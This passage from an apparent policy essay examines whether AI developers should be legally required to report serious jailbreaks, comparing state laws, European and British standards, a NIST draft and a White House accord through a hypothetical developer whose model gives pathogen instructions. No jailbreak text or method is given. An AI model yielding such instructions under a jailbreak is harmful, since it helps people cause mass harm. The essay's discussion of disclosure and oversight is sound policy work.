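Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other beyond the audit fee. An earlier version of California's SB 53, as described by the State Assembly, would have required yearly audits from 2030. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks and transparency, and reviews its internal controls. An auditor could discover that Alder had ignored its own deadline for fixing jailbreaks, but doesn't have to try to jailbreak the model.

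New York came close to requiring reports of unused jailbreaks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, defined a "safety incident" more broadly, to include the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and the unauthorized use of a model, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that produced usable pathogen instructions could well have met this definition. Alder would have had 72 hours to report it, and failing to do so could have brought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

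New York's governor negotiated an amendment to the RAISE Act and signed it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought the law closer to California's and might make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. It also removed the wording that could have covered jailbreaks. The amended Act lets the office that enforces it consider further reporting requirements, so New York can still restore some of that coverage without a new law.

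### Technical standards and the White House accord

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organization, used it as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard contain 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under these principles, developers should publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, prepare a plan for managing incidents, and test systems before release. They should also provide security updates where possible and have other ways to reduce the risk where it isn't. This last provision is relevant to jailbreaks of open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies that other people already have.

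These documents mainly concern attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. They contain little about people who misuse a model that is working normally. A developer could therefore publish a disclosure policy, exclude jailbreaks from it, as Google does, and still reasonably claim to meet the requirement.

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers estimate how a model could help someone cause serious harm, test whether safeguards would prevent this, and watch for misuse after release. It also recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers. Alder could follow this official guidance if it wanted to treat the researcher well, but she couldn't use it to make Alder do so.

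None of these documents is legally binding by itself. The word "shall" in the ETSI standard applies only to organizations that choose to follow the standard or have to follow it under a contract or another law. The state laws can give such standards legal force because they require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If Alder's framework says that it follows the ETSI standard's rule on disclosure policies, Alder must do so or risk a fine for breaking its own framework. NIST's draft can also influence what companies do before it is finished. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* treats it as a guide to how developers are likely to carry out their duties under state law.

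The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has less legal weight than a developer's framework. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

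An external auditor could examine how Alder handles jailbreak reports, and a board committee might ask why a serious report was still unresolved. But those accounts of the accord mention no deadline for fixing jailbreaks and no duty to report them. The federal government has stronger powers outside the accord, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5, though Executive Order 14409 provides only for voluntary testing.

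The accord also seems unlikely to replace the states' reporting rules. Each of the three states can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal rules on incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois also requires the federal rules on audits to be equivalent.

### Should developers have to report jailbreaks?

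The California Legislature gave two main reasons for requiring incident reports: developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient, and officials need timely information to respond to new dangers. Both reasons apply at least as well to a serious jailbreak that nobody has yet used. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary promise to notify officials, a legal duty to report such jailbreaks could apply the same test to every large developer, including those that exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs.

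Reporting a jailbreak before an attack also gives officials more options. They could ask a government institute to try the jailbreak on Birch's and Cedar's models, or warn hospitals about a particular kind of attack. After an attack, a report would mainly help them investigate. The government review that CNAS proposed would also work only for jailbreaks that officials hear about.

The European Commission makes the related argument in its Code that developers should keep records before an incident occurs, because information about its causes is often scattered and may disappear before they learn of it. Otherwise, Alder might discover after the hospital attack that it had deleted the logs showing who else had used the jailbreak.

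One argument against a duty to report is that it could produce too many reports, a concern Rumman Chowdhury has raised about reporting schemes in general. A single model can have many universal jailbreaks, and each could have many small variations. If the law fined Alder for reporting too little but never for reporting too much, Alder's lawyers would probably advise it to report everything. An agency with only a few specialists could then miss the pathogen jailbreak among hundreds of reports of minor ones, such as prompts that make a chatbot swear.

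Reports could also leak. California's lawmakers acknowledged that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety, and exempted them from the state's public records law. New York and Illinois did the same, and all three states will publish only anonymous totals. But these exemptions don't protect reports from hackers or careless staff. If all three states and the EU demanded the full prompt, Alder would have to send a dangerous document to at least four governments.

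The Frontier Model Forum's objection that companies would share less with one another is much weaker if the duty to report depends on a jailbreak's severity. But if Alder had to report every serious jailbreak its own staff found, it could avoid paperwork by looking less hard. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by also requiring regular testing, as the EU's Code does.

Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reporting rules in the three state laws have no such statement, but a state that added jailbreak reports to its rules could copy the Code's. The statement wouldn't prevent victims from suing a developer that had reported a jailbreak and then done nothing about it.

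The best argument for waiting is that there is no accepted way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. If a statute adopted one of the draft severity scales now, the scale could be out of date within months, and amending the statute might take a year. But this is mainly a reason to keep a detailed scale out of the statute. New York's office could write a narrow rule and revise it, and California already requires a yearly review of which models and developers its law should cover.

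A narrow rule could cover universal jailbreaks that the developer has reproduced and that give substantial help with CBRN weapons or major cyberattacks. In the first notice, the developer would state which models were affected, what kind of help they gave, and whether the jailbreak still worked. The developer would leave out the prompt and the models' answers, which a government laboratory could request if it needed to run its own tests. Developers could report less serious jailbreaks as a quarterly total.

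The deadline could depend on whether the developer had fixed the problem. If Alder blocked the jailbreak within a few days, a report within a month would probably be soon enough, although officials might still want to know whether other models were vulnerable. If the jailbreak still worked after 72 hours, Alder would have to report it immediately. Officials would then receive far fewer urgent reports about problems already fixed, and Alder would have a good reason to start on the fix the day the researcher wrote to it.
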